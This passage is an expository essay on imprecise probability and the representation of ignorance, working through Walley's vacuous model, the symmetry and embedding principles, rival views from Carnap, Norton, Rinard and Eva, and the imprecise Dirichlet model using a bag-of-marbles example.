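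That preference is weaker evidence for Walley than it looks, because it might come from suspicion of the person with the bag. People who offer bets often know something we don't, and a precise Bayesian can take account of this. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, attribute a related reluctance to bet on unknown urns to the same suspicion. We can remove the suspicion by supposing that a computer picked the price at random. Walley's argument then depends on whether declining both sides at 40 cents still seems reasonable, and a convinced Bayesian may say that it doesn't.

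The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey took a position between the two. He agreed with Levi that a rational person need not always have precise probabilities or definite preferences. But he thought a person could legitimately use equal probabilities to sharpen their opinions, and said he would adopt them as a precise description of his own uncertainty. Walley could allow Jeffrey to bet according to equal probabilities, since the bets would all fall within the permitted range. They would disagree about whether equal probabilities describe ignorance or go beyond it.

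### Logical probability without the single number

Walley said that his interpretation is "not necessarily subjective", even though it uses betting rates and the theory has its roots in the work of de Finetti, a committed subjectivist. He thought that in some problems the evidence alone may determine the limits of a person's buying and selling prices, which would make the lower and upper probabilities logical. He also thought that a computer program might "encode a system of inductive logic" if its subject was narrow enough and it needed no personal judgements from its users. Here he cited his own paper on the bag of marbles.

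So Walley's objection to precise probabilities is separate from the dispute between logical and subjective views of probability. Keynes, his obvious predecessor, held that logical probabilities often have no numerical value and that we can't always say which of two is greater. Walley named Keynes, de Finetti, Good and Terrence Fine among the writers who had especially influenced his view of probabilistic reasoning. According to the encyclopedia's appendix, it is unclear whether Keynes would have approved of the modern theory. Walley's full case against the dogma of precision is in the fifth chapter of his 1991 book, which covers the different sources of imprecision and whether any precise model is adequate for complete ignorance.

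Walley aimed the charge of dogma at Bayesians, and took de Finetti's theory as his model of their position. Applying the charge to Carnap extends Walley's argument. Carnap and de Finetti disagreed about whether logic can determine a person's credences, but both assumed that each credence is one number. In 1955, Carnap explained evidential probability in terms of betting, but his explanation limited only the odds for bets in favour of a hypothesis. To get a single number, we must also assume that the evidence sets the matching limit on bets against the hypothesis, and a logical theory of evidence doesn't need that assumption.

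Carnap had found no logical ground for choosing between λ = 2 and λ = 10. After two red marbles, the probability that the third is red is 3/4 if λ = 2 and 7/12 if λ = 10. Someone who followed Walley could keep both values and say that the evidence supports betting on red at rates below 7/12 and against it at rates above 3/4. Logic would determine this interval once we had settled which values of λ to admit.

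But this would not express ignorance about the first marble drawn from the bag. Before the first draw, every method in Carnap's continuum with a positive λ gives red a probability of 1/k, where k is the number of colours on the list. A person who kept all these methods would leave open how quickly to learn from the marbles, but they would still give a single probability that the first one is red, and it would depend on how they had divided the colours. To express ignorance about the first marble, they would have to let the starting probability vary too.

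## How does an interval from 0 to 1 avoid the paradox?

Someone who knows nothing about the bag can have a lower probability of 0 for red and an upper probability of 1. They are not disposed to pay even a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the marble is red, or to sell that ticket for 99 cents. Walley models complete ignorance with *vacuous* probabilities, which have these limits for every event that is neither certain nor impossible.

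We can describe the same state in terms of gambles. A person with vacuous probabilities will buy a gamble only for less than its worst possible reward, and sell it only for more than its best. Suppose a gamble pays $5 if the marble is red, $2 if it is blue and $3 otherwise. They will buy it at any price below $2, because they can't lose, and sell it at any price above $5. Between those prices they are undecided. In the earlier notation, L(X) = min X and U(X) = max X. Walley's first axiom requires everyone's buying price to be at least min X, so this person commits to nothing beyond what coherence requires.

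The third description is that their credal set contains every probability function on the list of colours. Because each colour has an upper probability of 1, the credal set must include a function that makes red certain, another that makes blue certain, and so on. A credal set also includes all mixtures of its members, and mixing these extreme functions can produce any probability function on the list. For example, mixing "certainly red", "certainly blue" and "certainly other" in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives red, blue and other those probabilities. In this vacuous case the intervals capture all of the person's opinions, whereas in the football example the intervals for win, draw and loss left some out.

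A person with vacuous probabilities about the contents of the bag doesn't treat the values between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Doing so would bring back the paradox, this time for proportions. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the possible proportions of red marbles would value a ticket on red at exactly 50 cents, and give a probability of 1/4 to the hypothesis that more than three quarters of the marbles are red. If they instead spread their probability evenly over the possible proportions of red, blue and other, these figures would fall to 33 cents and 1/16. A person with vacuous probabilities has the interval from 0 to 1 for the hypothesis about three quarters too.

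### The marbles again

The table applies both methods to the lists of colours that caused the trouble.

| List of alternatives | Probability of red if all alternatives are equal | Vacuous interval for red |
|---|---|---|
| Red, not red | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Red, blue, other | 1/3 | 0 to 1 |
| Red, light blue, dark blue, other | 1/4 | 0 to 1 |
| Crimson, scarlet, other reds, not red | 3/4 | 0 to 1 |

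However the possibilities are listed, the credal set includes a function that gives red a probability of 1 and another that gives it 0, so the interval for red is always 0 to 1.

The earlier contradiction came from adding probabilities. Each function in the credal set is still additive, but the lower and upper probabilities need only satisfy inequalities. The lower probability of "blue or other" must be at least the sum of the lower probabilities of blue and other, which is 0 + 0, and its upper probability must be at most the sum of their upper probabilities, which is 1 + 1. An interval from 0 to 1 meets both conditions. Although no single function in the set treats the colours equally on every list, the set as a whole does, because if one function gives red 0.5 and blue 0.3, another gives red 0.3 and blue 0.5.

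The other puzzles disappear in the same way. "There is no more water than wine" gets the interval from 0 to 1 whether we describe the mixture by the ratio of water to wine or of wine to water. It also no longer follows that Keynes's unseen object is certain to be a book if it is red. "It is red" and "it is a red book" both have the interval from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make the ratio of their probabilities 1. A red object is certainly a book on some functions in the credal set and certainly not a book on others.

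### Symmetry and embedding

The interval from 0 to 1 removes the contradiction, and two requirements rule out narrower intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, follow Walley in holding that any model of ignorance should satisfy both requirements.

- The *symmetry principle*: if we know nothing about which alternative is true, relabelling the alternatives should not change our probabilities.
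- The *embedding principle*: the probability of an event should not depend on the list of possibilities that contains it, so splitting or merging other categories should make no difference.

Carnap's symmetry requirement applied to individual marbles, whereas the symmetry principle here applies to colours. His measure m-star satisfies the symmetry principle but violates the embedding principle, because the probability of red falls when we divide "not red". His later system of widths satisfies the embedding principle but violates the symmetry principle, because swapping the labels of a wide colour and a narrow one would change their probabilities. No precise probability can satisfy both principles on the lists in the table.

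De Cooman and Miranda consider someone who is completely ignorant about a die. Symmetry requires each face to have the same lower probability, but any value from 0 to 1/6 is coherent. For a list of K colours, the highest coherent value is 1/K. A lower probability of 0.01 for each colour is therefore coherent on a list of 100 colours but not on a list of 101, where the lower probabilities would add up to more than 1. If a person's lower probability for red has to be coherent on every list, however long, it must be 0.

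We can also derive the whole interval from three colours. Suppose red has lower probability a and upper probability b.

1. On the list "red, blue, other", symmetry gives all three the interval from a to b.
2. Merge red and blue, so that the list is "red or blue, other". By the embedding principle, "other" keeps its interval, and by symmetry "red or blue" must have the same one.
3. Coherence requires the lower probability of "red or blue" to be at least the sum of the lower probabilities of red and blue. So a ≥ 2a, and since a can't be negative, a = 0.
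4. On the list "red, not red", the same reasoning gives "not red" a lower probability of 0. The upper probability of red is 1 minus this, so b = 1.

Suppose someone used the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 instead. They would pay 9 cents for a ticket on red and 9 cents for a ticket on blue. Together these tickets pay $1 if the marble is red or blue, so the person should be willing to pay 18 cents for a ticket on "red or blue". But their lower probability for that event is also supposed to be 0.1, so they would pay at most 10 cents for it.

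Piatti and colleagues find this kind of argument compelling, and credit Walley's 1991 book with the proof that only the vacuous model satisfies both principles. The proof uses two of the assumptions behind the marble paradox, equal treatment within a list and no privileged list, but does not assume a single additive probability. Someone who thinks one list is better than the others, as Carnap did within a chosen language, can reject the embedding principle and use a narrower interval or a single number. This is hard to defend for the bag, because we made up the lists ourselves.

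### Rinard's dilemma

Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, draws a much less favourable conclusion from nearly the same mathematics. Her example, adapted from van Fraassen, is a factory that makes identical cubes with sides of at most 2 feet. The length of a side is either between 0 and 1 foot or between 1 and 2. The area of a face is at most 4 square feet, which can be divided into four ranges, each one square foot wide. "Length at most 1" and "area at most 1" are the same proposition, but it gets probability 1/2 if the two length ranges are equally probable and 1/4 if the four area ranges are. The philosophers James Joyce and Brian Weatherson had proposed giving every length range and every area range the probability interval from 0 to 1.

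Rinard thinks an interval that reaches 0 or 1 is never rational, partly because it can make learning from experience impossible. Joyce had also considered narrower intervals, and Rinard proves that none of them works. Suppose every alternative on both lists has the interval from c to d, with c above 0 and d below 1. A function in the credal set that gives one length probability d gives the other 1 − d, so the two lengths can have the same interval only if c equals 1 − d. If a function gives the smallest area probability d, the other three areas must share the remaining c, but each of them must have at least c. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, three areas would have to share a probability of 0.1 and also have at least 0.1 each.

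Leaving out one or both endpoints of the interval doesn't help. Rinard also considers giving every alternative the same set of two values, 1/4 and 1/2, which looks natural because these are the two answers that caused the paradox. This fails because if the smallest area has probability 1/2, the other three must add up to 1/2, but at 1/4 or more each, they add up to at least 3/4.

Walley could accept the whole proof, since it excludes only intervals that he excludes too. Rinard concludes that we can't use cases like the cube factory to argue for sets of probabilities over single ones, because these cases are very difficult for both approaches, but she does not conclude that we should give up sets of probabilities. Her conclusion about these cases depends on her separate argument against 0 and 1 as endpoints. Without that argument, the proof is a further reason to think that equal treatment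 on both lists requires the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1.

### The only state that no transformation changes

De Cooman and Miranda also derive the vacuous model without changing the list. They use *transformations*, rules that replace each possibility on a list with a possibility on the same list. A transformation may swap red and blue, or it may replace several colours with one, for example by turning both red and "other" into blue. It turns a gamble into a new one that pays for each colour what the old gamble paid for that colour's replacement. De Cooman and Miranda require that a completely ignorant person who accepts a gamble also accept every gamble that a transformation makes from it.

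Only vacuous probabilities meet this requirement. Suppose someone accepts a gamble that pays $5 if the marble is red or "other" but costs them $1 if it is blue. If we replace every colour with blue, the new gamble costs them $1 whatever happens, so by accepting it they would be certain to lose. We can do the same to any gamble that loses for at least one colour. A coherent person who meets the requirement can therefore accept only gambles that never lose, so they will pay no more for a gamble than its worst reward. Vacuous probabilities do meet the requirement, because a gamble that never loses still never loses after a transformation.

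The proof is short because the requirement is so strong. It applies when we exchange red and blue, which seems harmless if we know nothing about either, but also when we replace every colour with blue. In that case we know exactly what the new gamble will pay, so it is less obvious that we should treat it like the old one. De Cooman and Miranda show that for coherent probabilities the requirement is equivalent to the symmetry and embedding principles together. Those principles are easier to judge separately, and I think they provide the better argument.

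It is also equivalent to the Revised Principle of Insufficient Reason, which says that an ignorant person has no reason to prefer one gamble to another unless it pays at least as much whatever happens. For example, the principle leaves them undecided about a free gamble that pays $1,000 for every colour except navy and costs them one cent for navy. Laplace's version, by contrast, made them indifferent between red and blue.

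The model stays consistent because it distinguishes indecision from indifference. Suppose a person were indifferent between a gamble and every transformation of it. They would value the gamble in the proof at $5 if we replaced every colour with red, and at −$1 if we replaced every colour with blue. De Cooman and Miranda prove that anyone with such valuations is open to a sure loss. A person with vacuous probabilities avoids this because they need not consider the gambles equally valuable.

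The paradox returns if we read the interval as a range containing a hidden precise credence. If that credence reflected the person's ignorance, it would have to stay the same when we relabelled the colours, so it would again depend on the list of colours. Walley rejects this reading, and he has to in order to avoid the paradox.

### What a person must still know

Someone with vacuous probabilities must still know which events are possible and which are certain. If they learn that the bag contains no green marbles, both limits for green become 0 and both limits for "not green" become 1. Their probabilities for the other colours can remain vacuous. De Cooman and Miranda describe this more general state as knowing only that the truth lies within some set of possibilities.

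To give red the interval from 0 to 1, we need only accept that the marble might be red and might not be. We don't have to list or count the other colours, so we need to know much less than Carnap did. This suits Walley's bag of marbles, which he introduced as a case where we may be unable to say what all the outcomes are. A colour that nobody has thought of is included in "not red".

But it now matters a great deal whether we consider an event possible, because under complete ignorance its upper probability can only be 0 or 1. If we rule out that the marble glows in the dark, that event has an upper probability of 0. Admitting it as a remote possibility, while knowing nothing else about it, raises the upper probability to 1.

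We must also know how propositions are related, for example that scarlet is a shade of red. Norton states this assumption for his own theory, in which a person doesn't know which contingent propositions are true but knows the logical connections between them. (A contingent proposition is one that logic alone makes neither true nor false.) People often lack such knowledge. A reader who doesn't know what a Platythliptic Coefficient is can't tell whether one could be a perfect cube. If none could be, the right limits are 0 and 0, not 0 and 1.

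### Norton: one value for everything uncertain

Norton's theory also gives up the single additive probability, but it doesn't use intervals. In complete ignorance, every contingent proposition has the same degree of belief, which he calls I. The only other degrees are certainty, for logical truths, and complete disbelief, for contradictions. I is not a number, so we can't add the degrees of two contingent propositions. Norton assumes only that we can sometimes compare degrees, and that a proposition never has a lower degree than one that entails it.

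One of his arguments uses merging, as the embedding argument does. If we are indifferent between the colours on a list, they all have the same degree. If we merge red and blue and are still indifferent, "red or blue" has the same degree as each of the other colours. Merging did not change the degrees of those other colours, so "red or blue" has the same degree as "red".

In his other argument, Norton imagines two code books with numbered messages about land and sea. Each number stands for a message in one book and for its negation in the other, such as "sea" and "not sea". If we are ignorant enough, finding out that we have the wrong book should not change how strongly we believe the message with a given number. A contingent proposition and its negation must therefore have the same degree of belief.

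In the marble example, red entails "not blue", so "not blue" has at least the degree of red. Since "not blue" has the same degree as blue, blue has at least the degree of red. By the same reasoning, red has at least the degree of blue. So red, blue, "not red" and "not blue" all have the degree I.

This looks much like the vacuous model with I written in place of "0 to 1". But Norton thinks that a credal set represents ignorance indirectly, because it uses additive functions to imitate beliefs that are not additive. He also argues that the imitation is incomplete, because a state of ignorance should stay the same if we exchange every proposition with its negation, and the set of all probability functions does not. For example, suppose a function gives red, blue and other the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we give each colour the probability of its negation, the figures become 0.5, 0.7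 and 0.8. These add up to 2 instead of 1, so the result is not a probability function and is not in the set.

The intervals pass Norton's test, since "red" and "not red" both have the interval from 0 to 1. Walley can reply that the functions only represent betting dispositions mathematically, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the dispositions also fail the test. A person with vacuous probabilities who is offered a free ticket on either "blue" or "blue or other" should take "blue or other", which pays whenever "blue" does and sometimes when it doesn't. If we replace each proposition with its negation, this becomes a preference for "red" over "not blue", which the person should not have. Norton is therefore right that a difference between "blue" and "blue or other" remains in the vacuous model but not in his own theory. Whether this counts against intervals depends on whether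 complete ignorance should remove that difference.

### Eva: making no comparison

Eva argues against Norton's view in *Principles of Indifference*. He restates it in terms of comparative confidence, so that a completely ignorant person is equally confident in all contingent propositions. He then imagines offering someone who knows only the size limit for the cubes a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if a face has an area between 1 and 2 square feet. For a small price, they can exchange it for a ticket that pays the same if the area is between 1 and 4 square feet. Eva assumes that a person who is equally confident in two propositions should not pay to exchange a bet on one for the same bet on the other. Norton's ignorant person must then refuse to pay even a cent for the wider range, which Eva considers plainly irrational.

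Norton could reject the assumption, since he developed his degrees to describe how far evidence supports a proposition, not how people should bet. But then he could not use them to advise anyone about the tickets. A person with vacuous probabilities is in a slightly better position. The wider ticket adds a bet on areas between 2 and 4 square feet, for which they have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. They aren't disposed to pay for the addition, but they may reasonably do so, and they should take it if it is free.

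Eva proposes that a person with no relevant evidence should make no comparison between the alternatives on any list. For example, they would not be more confident in either red or blue, nor equally confident in both. This avoids Norton's result because a lack of comparison is not transitive. A person may make no comparison between "blue" and "red", or between "red" and "blue or other", and still be more confident in "blue or other" than in "blue".

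Eva adds two conditions. A person should be at least as confident in a proposition as in anything that entails it, and if they are at least as confident in q as in p, they should be at least as confident in "not p" as in "not q". He proves that someone with no evidence can then be at least as confident in q as in p only when p entails q.

An example with overlapping propositions shows how the proof works. Suppose someone is at least as confident in "red or blue" as in "red or green". The condition on negations then requires them to be at least as confident in "neither red nor green" as in "neither red nor blue". "Green" entails "neither red nor blue", so they must be at least as confident in "neither red nor green" as in "green". But "red", "green" and "neither red nor green" form a list of alternatives, and Eva's principle does not allow comparisons within a list.

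The vacuous credal set leads to the same comparisons as Eva's. If p entails q, every probability function gives q at least the probability of p. If p doesn't entail q, some function gives p probability 1 and q probability 0. Walley and Eva therefore agree about which propositions an ignorant person should be more confident in. Eva still prefers comparisons to intervals, partly because vacuous probabilities can prevent learning.

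Eva and Walley disagree about whether ignorance also determines betting limits. Eva illustrates his principle with four alternatives and four probability functions, each of which gives 0.7 to one alternative and 0.1 to each of the others. Infinitely many other sets of functions also yield the comparisons he wants, and he doesn't regard any of these sets as the person's real state of mind. If the alternatives are red, light blue, dark blue and other, the interval is 0.1 to 0.7 for red and 0.3 to 0.9 for "not red". Eva's principle permits these intervals because neither red nor "not red" is more probable than the other on all four functions. Walley's symmetry principle rules them out because a person with these limits would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on "not red" but only 10 cents for a ticket on red.

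## How does Walley's model learn from a few marbles?

Someone who starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for the probability of red needs a rule for narrowing it as marbles come out of the bag. Walley (1996) proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, named after a family of probability distributions that statisticians already used for such problems. The model applies Bayes' rule to many priors, and the lowest and highest results become the ends of the new interval.

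### A set of priors

Suppose the person puts each marble back before drawing the next, so that the proportions of the colours stay the same. With k colours, call these unknown proportions θ_1 to θ_k (theta). If we knew them, we could calculate the probability of any sequence of draws. A particular sequence with n_1 marbles of the first colour, n_2 of the second and so on has the probability

θ_1^n_1 × θ_2^n_2 × … × θ_k^n_k.

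We don't know the proportions, so a Bayesian needs a prior that spreads probability over all the values they could have. A *Dirichlet prior* has a density proportional to

θ_1^(st_1 − 1) × θ_2^(st_2 − 1) × … × θ_k^(st_k − 1),

where s is a positive number and t_1 to t_k are positive shares that add up to 1. The share t_j is the average proportion of colour j under the prior, and so also the probability that the first marble has that colour. The number s is the prior's strength. With two colours and equal shares, s = 2 makes both exponents zero, so every proportion of red is equally probable. A larger s concentrates the probability on bags that are about half red, and a smaller s shifts it towards bags that are nearly all one colour.

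Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the draws. Both are products of powers of the same proportions, so we only have to add the exponents, and the exponent of θ_j becomes n_j + st_j − 1. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution. After n draws its strength is n + s, and the average proportion of colour j, which is also the probability that the next marble has that colour, is

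P(next is of colour j) = (n_j + st_j) / (n + s).

This is Carnap's rule with s in place of λ and t_j in place of 1/k. The rules match because, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, when the order of the draws doesn't matter, only Dirichlet priors satisfy Johnson's assumption that a colour's probability depends only on n_j and n. Someone who follows Carnap with a finite λ above zero therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with a Dirichlet prior and equal shares.

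Walley kept s fixed but let the shares take every possible set of values. The person's credal set before the first draw comes from all the Dirichlet priors with that s, including one that makes red almost certain and another that makes it almost impossible. After the draws, we apply Bayes' rule to each prior and look for the extremes. The probability of colour j is lowest as t_j approaches 0 and highest as it approaches 1:

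- lower probability: n_j / (n + s)
- upper probability: (n_j + s) / (n + s)

The interval is the range of answers Carnap's rule gives when we set λ = s and try every possible set of shares instead of only equal ones. Before any draws it runs from 0 to 1. After n draws its width is s/(n + s) for every colour.

The model does not require each of these priors to be believable. In *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, Walley (2002) contrasts his use of sets of priors with that of "robust" Bayesians, who make the same calculations but regard the priors as plausible candidates for a correct one. Walley does not assume this about his own sets in that paper, which fits his view that an interval is not a range of possible values for a hidden number.

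### What s does

Like λ, s acts as a number of imaginary draws. We get the lower limit by supposing that none of the imaginary marbles was red, and the upper limit by supposing that all of them were. Bernard points out that s is also the number of real draws needed to halve the interval's original width. With s = 2, the interval has a width of 1/2 after two draws, 1/10 after 18 and 1/100 after 198. Walley suggested small values such as 1 or 2, and the choice between them is disputed.

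*Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) gives an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Each colour receives n_j/(n + s) of one unit of probability, and the remaining s/(n + s) is left uncommitted. For an event that is neither certain nor impossible, the lower probability is the total committed to the colours it covers, and the upper probability is that total plus the uncommitted s/(n + s).

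The model prices gambles in the same way. A person's highest buying price is a weighted average of the mean reward the gamble would have brought on the n draws so far, with weight n/(n + s), and its worst possible reward, with weight s/(n + s). The lowest selling price uses the best possible reward instead of the worst. As n grows, the mean gets more weight.

### Six marbles

Walley's draws were blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The table shows how the intervals for red and blue change after each one.

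| Latest draw | Red, s = 1 | Red, s = 2 | Blue, s = 1 | Blue, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Blue | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Green | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Blue | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 2/5 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 2/5 to 4/5 |
| Blue | 0 to 1/5 | 0 to 1/3 | 3/5 to 4/5 | 1/2 to 5/6 |
| Green | 0 to 1/6 | 0 to 2/7 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 3/7 to 5/7 |
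| Red | 1/7 to 2/7 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 3/7 to 4/7 | 3/8 to 5/8 |

The first five draws lowered only the upper limit for red, since its lower limit was already 0. The sixth raised both limits. With s = 2, the person will now buy a $1 ticket on red for less than 12.5 cents and sell one for more than 37.5 cents. The observed frequency of red, 1/6, is inside the interval, as it always is in this model.

The gamble that pays $5 for red, $2 for blue and $3 otherwise would have paid an average of $2.83 on these six draws. With s = 2, the person will now buy it at any price below about $2.63 and sell it at any price above about $3.38. Before the first draw, those limits were $2 and $5.

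A colour that has not come up, such as yellow, has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of s/(n + s), which is 1/7 with s = 1 and 1/4 with s = 2. The interval is the same for "some colour we haven't yet seen". The person won't pay anything for a ticket on yellow and won't sell one cheaply.

The model can also leave colours unranked. With s = 2, blue is more probable than red under every prior in the set, because blue is two marbles ahead. Red would need both imaginary marbles just to draw level, and no prior in the set gives it both. Green is only one marble ahead of red, and a prior with a large enough share for red reverses the order. The person is therefore undecided between a ticket on green and the same ticket on red.

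### The next marble and the rest of the bag

These intervals are limits for betting on the next draw, and they are much narrower than the range of plausible proportions of red marbles in the bag. Lee, who reworked Walley's examples in the programming language R, gives a range that contains the true proportion with a posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the set. With s = 2, it runs from 0.3% to 66%.

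The model also gives an interval for the probability of a hypothesis, such as that at least half the marbles are red. Before the draws, this interval was 0 to 1. Afterwards, with s = 2, it is 0.008 to 0.227, so the person would bet against the hypothesis at moderate odds. With s = 1, the probability that none of the next six draws is red is between 0.23 and 0.50.

Bernard notes that he and Walley later derived the same predictions without mentioning unknown proportions. They assumed only that the order of the draws, past and future, does not affect their probability. This version suits someone who would rather make claims about marbles they will see than about a proportion they may never observe.

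### Dividing the colours again

Walley's *representation invariance principle* is that inferences should not depend on the list of possibilities. It resembles the embedding principle, but it also applies after we have seen some data.

Suppose we replace "red" with nine shades of red, and the red marble in the sample is crimson. The total share of the nine shades can still be anything between 0 and 1, and we have still seen one red marble in six. With s = 2, the interval for red therefore stays at 1/8 to 3/8. Under m-star, the same change to the list "red, not red" raised the probability of red from 0.25 to 0.625.

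When we merge several colours in a Dirichlet distribution, their counts and shares add up, so the merged list has an imprecise Dirichlet model with the same s. The calculation depends on this property, which would fail if s grew with the number of colours, as λ does under m-star.

We can't find the upper probability of red by adding the upper probabilities of its shades. With s = 2, crimson has an upper probability of 3/8 and each of the other eight shades has 1/4, which adds up to 19/8. This sum is too high because each figure counts both imaginary marbles as that shade, so the same two marbles are counted nine times.

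Invariance alone doesn't lead to Walley's rule. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, study every coherent method of predicting the next draw that doesn't depend on the order of the draws and gives the same answers however we merge or relabel the colours. One such method keeps the interval from 0 to 1 however many marbles are drawn. To learn from the draws, a person has to add a further assumption, which de Cooman and colleagues call a "leap of faith".

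One way to do this is to decide in advance, for each n, what lower probability to give a colour seen once in n draws. De Cooman and colleagues then look for the most cautious predictions that are consistent with those lower probabilities and pass the test of invariance. These predictions are mixtures of the observed frequencies and the vacuous model. Walley's rule is the mixture that gives the frequencies weight n/(n + s).

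De Cooman and colleagues also find that, among the mixtures that learn at all, only Walley's rule gives predictions that don't depend on past draws of a color once that color has been ruled out for the next marble. Suppose that after the six draws someone glimpses the seventh marble and tells us only that it is red or blue. The interval for red is then the same as if we had thrown away the two green draws. With one red among the remaining four draws and s = 2, it is 1/6 to 1/2. This is attractive, since past green marbles seem to have no bearing on whether a marble that isn't green is red or blue. They left open whether any methods outside the family of mixtures also have this property.

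### A wheel of colours

In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) reject the representation invariance principle and propose a method that violates it. They picture each colour as one segment of a wheel. We don't know the segments' sizes or order. Six draws mark six points on the rim and divide it into six arcs, and the next draw is equally likely to fall in any of these arcs.

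Blue came up three times. Blue has only one segment, so its three points must be adjacent, and the two arcs between them are certainly blue. The arcs on either side might also be blue. Blue therefore has a probability between 2/6 and 4/6. Red has only one point, so no arc is certainly red, and red's probability is between 0 and 2/6.

Their method handles new colours better than Walley's does. Once more than one colour has come up, a new colour can lie only in an arc between two points of different colours. Walley's sequence has three such arcs, so "some colour we haven't yet seen" has an upper probability of 3/6. It would be 1/6 if all six marbles had been blue, and 1 if all six had been different. Walley's model with s = 1 gives 1/7 in all three cases, and critics who discussed his paper objected to this. The objection is reasonable, because six different colours in six draws are a good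 reason to expect a seventh.

Coolen and Augustin's intervals have a drawback, since they depend on how we record the draws. Suppose four draws give red, yellow, blue and white. If we record all four colours, the interval for drawing red or yellow next is 0 to 1. If we record "red or yellow" twice and "other" twice, the interval is 1/4 to 3/4. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 1/3 to 2/3 for both records.

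Coolen and Augustin defend this dependence. A more detailed description spreads the same data over more categories, so they expect less precise answers, much as a statistical model with more parameters tends to predict less well. They add that we should not use details missing from a coarse record to judge the answers drawn from it. That is fair if the details are lost, but someone who watched the marbles come out still knows them. It is odd that this observer could narrow their interval by deciding to treat red and yellow as one colour.

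We can't keep both advantages, because the number of different colours in the sample depends on how finely we divide them, and a rule that uses this number will violate Walley's principle. Whether to give up the principle depends on whether our list of colours reflects real differences between kinds of marble or only the words we happened to use. We don't know which is true of the bag, and this favours Walley. A biologist counting species in a forest would have better grounds for using the number of kinds.

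### Four precise priors on the same data

Statisticians have proposed several single priors to represent ignorance. The best-known are all Dirichlet priors with equal shares, which differ in how many imaginary draws they add for each of the k categories. Lee recalculates Walley's comparison of such priors on three lists. The table gives the probability, after the six draws, that the next marble is red.

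| Prior | Imaginary draws per category | Red, not red | Four colours, one of them red | Two shades of red, not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Perks | 1/k | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.238 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.267 |
| Bayes–Laplace | 1 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Walley, s = 1 | – | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.143 to 0.286 |
| Walley, s = 2 | – | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

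The Bayes–Laplace prior gives the same predictions as Carnap's m-star. Like the Perks and Jeffreys priors, it is coherent and treats all categories on a given list alike, but the probabilities it gives depend on which list is used. All three priors therefore violate the embedding principle and the representation invariance principle.

Haldane's prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, satisfies both principles and leads to the straight rule. But it is *improper*, meaning that its density has an infinite total, and Bernard counts it as incoherent. De Cooman and colleagues show that its predictions are consistent only for a person who is certain from the start that every marble will have the same colour, without knowing which colour. The second marble in Walley's sequence differs in colour from the first, which would prove this person wrong.

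No other single-valued rule would do better, because any such rule must either depend on the list of categories or follow the data as closely as Haldane's does. Suppose a rule doesn't depend on the list, so that the probability of a category depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of draws. If we split a colour that hasn't come up into two shades, the colour and both shades must have the same probability. The shades' probabilities also add up to the colour's, so all three must be 0. If we could tell the six marbles in the sample apart by shade, the six shades would have equal probabilities adding up to 1, or 1/6 each. Red has also come up once, so it must have probability 1/6 too. The same reasoning leads to the observed frequency in every case.

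Bernard connects the precise priors to Walley's model by keeping a prior fixed and varying the list of categories. If J of the K categories are kinds of red, Perks's rule gives red the probability (n_red + J/K)/(n + 1). Across all possible lists, this probability ranges from n_red/(n + 1) to (n_red + 1)/(n + 1), which is Walley's interval for s = 1.

So a person could reach Walley's interval by starting with Perks's prior and admitting that they have no reason to prefer one list of colours to another. On this view, the width of the interval measures how much the answer depends on the arbitrary choice of list. The same procedure gives the interval from 0 to 1 for both the Jeffreys and Bayes–Laplace rules, because the strength of their priors increases with the number of categories.

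### Does it matter why the drawing stopped?

Jeffreys's prior also breaks the *likelihood principle*, by which our conclusions should depend on the data only through the *likelihood*, the probability of what we actually observed under each hypothesis. Multiplying all these probabilities by the same number should not change our conclusions.

In Walley's sequence, the only red marble came last. The person might have planned to draw six marbles or to stop at the first red one. If θ is the proportion of red marbles, the probability of five marbles that aren't red followed by a red one is (1 − θ)^5 × θ under either plan. By the likelihood principle, the plan should not affect what we conclude about θ.

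In Jeffreys's method, the prior depends on the plan for when to stop drawing. With the categories "red" and "not red", the method adds half an imaginary draw to each if the number of draws was fixed, which gives red a probability of 1.5/7, or 0.21. If the plan was to stop at the first red marble, it adds half a draw to "not red" and nothing to "red", which gives red a probability of 1/6.5, or 0.15.

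Standard significance tests have the same feature. Suppose we test the hypothesis that half the marbles are red by calculating the probability of drawing so few reds if it were true. With six planned draws, the probability of one red or none is 7/64, or 0.11. Under the other plan, none of the first five draws can be red, and the probability of that is 1/32, or 0.03. Many researchers would keep the hypothesis under the first plan and reject it under the second, although they had seen the same marbles in the same order.

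Walley's model gives the same intervals under both plans because it uses only the likelihood and a set of priors that does not depend on the plan. This matters little in practice for the bag, but in a medical trial the decision to stop affects patients.

### Two treatments for newborn babies

Walley's second data set came from trials of two treatments for newborn babies whose hearts and lungs were failing. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes the background. For many years, at least 80% of babies with a severe form of the condition died on conventional treatment. In 1977 doctors introduced extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

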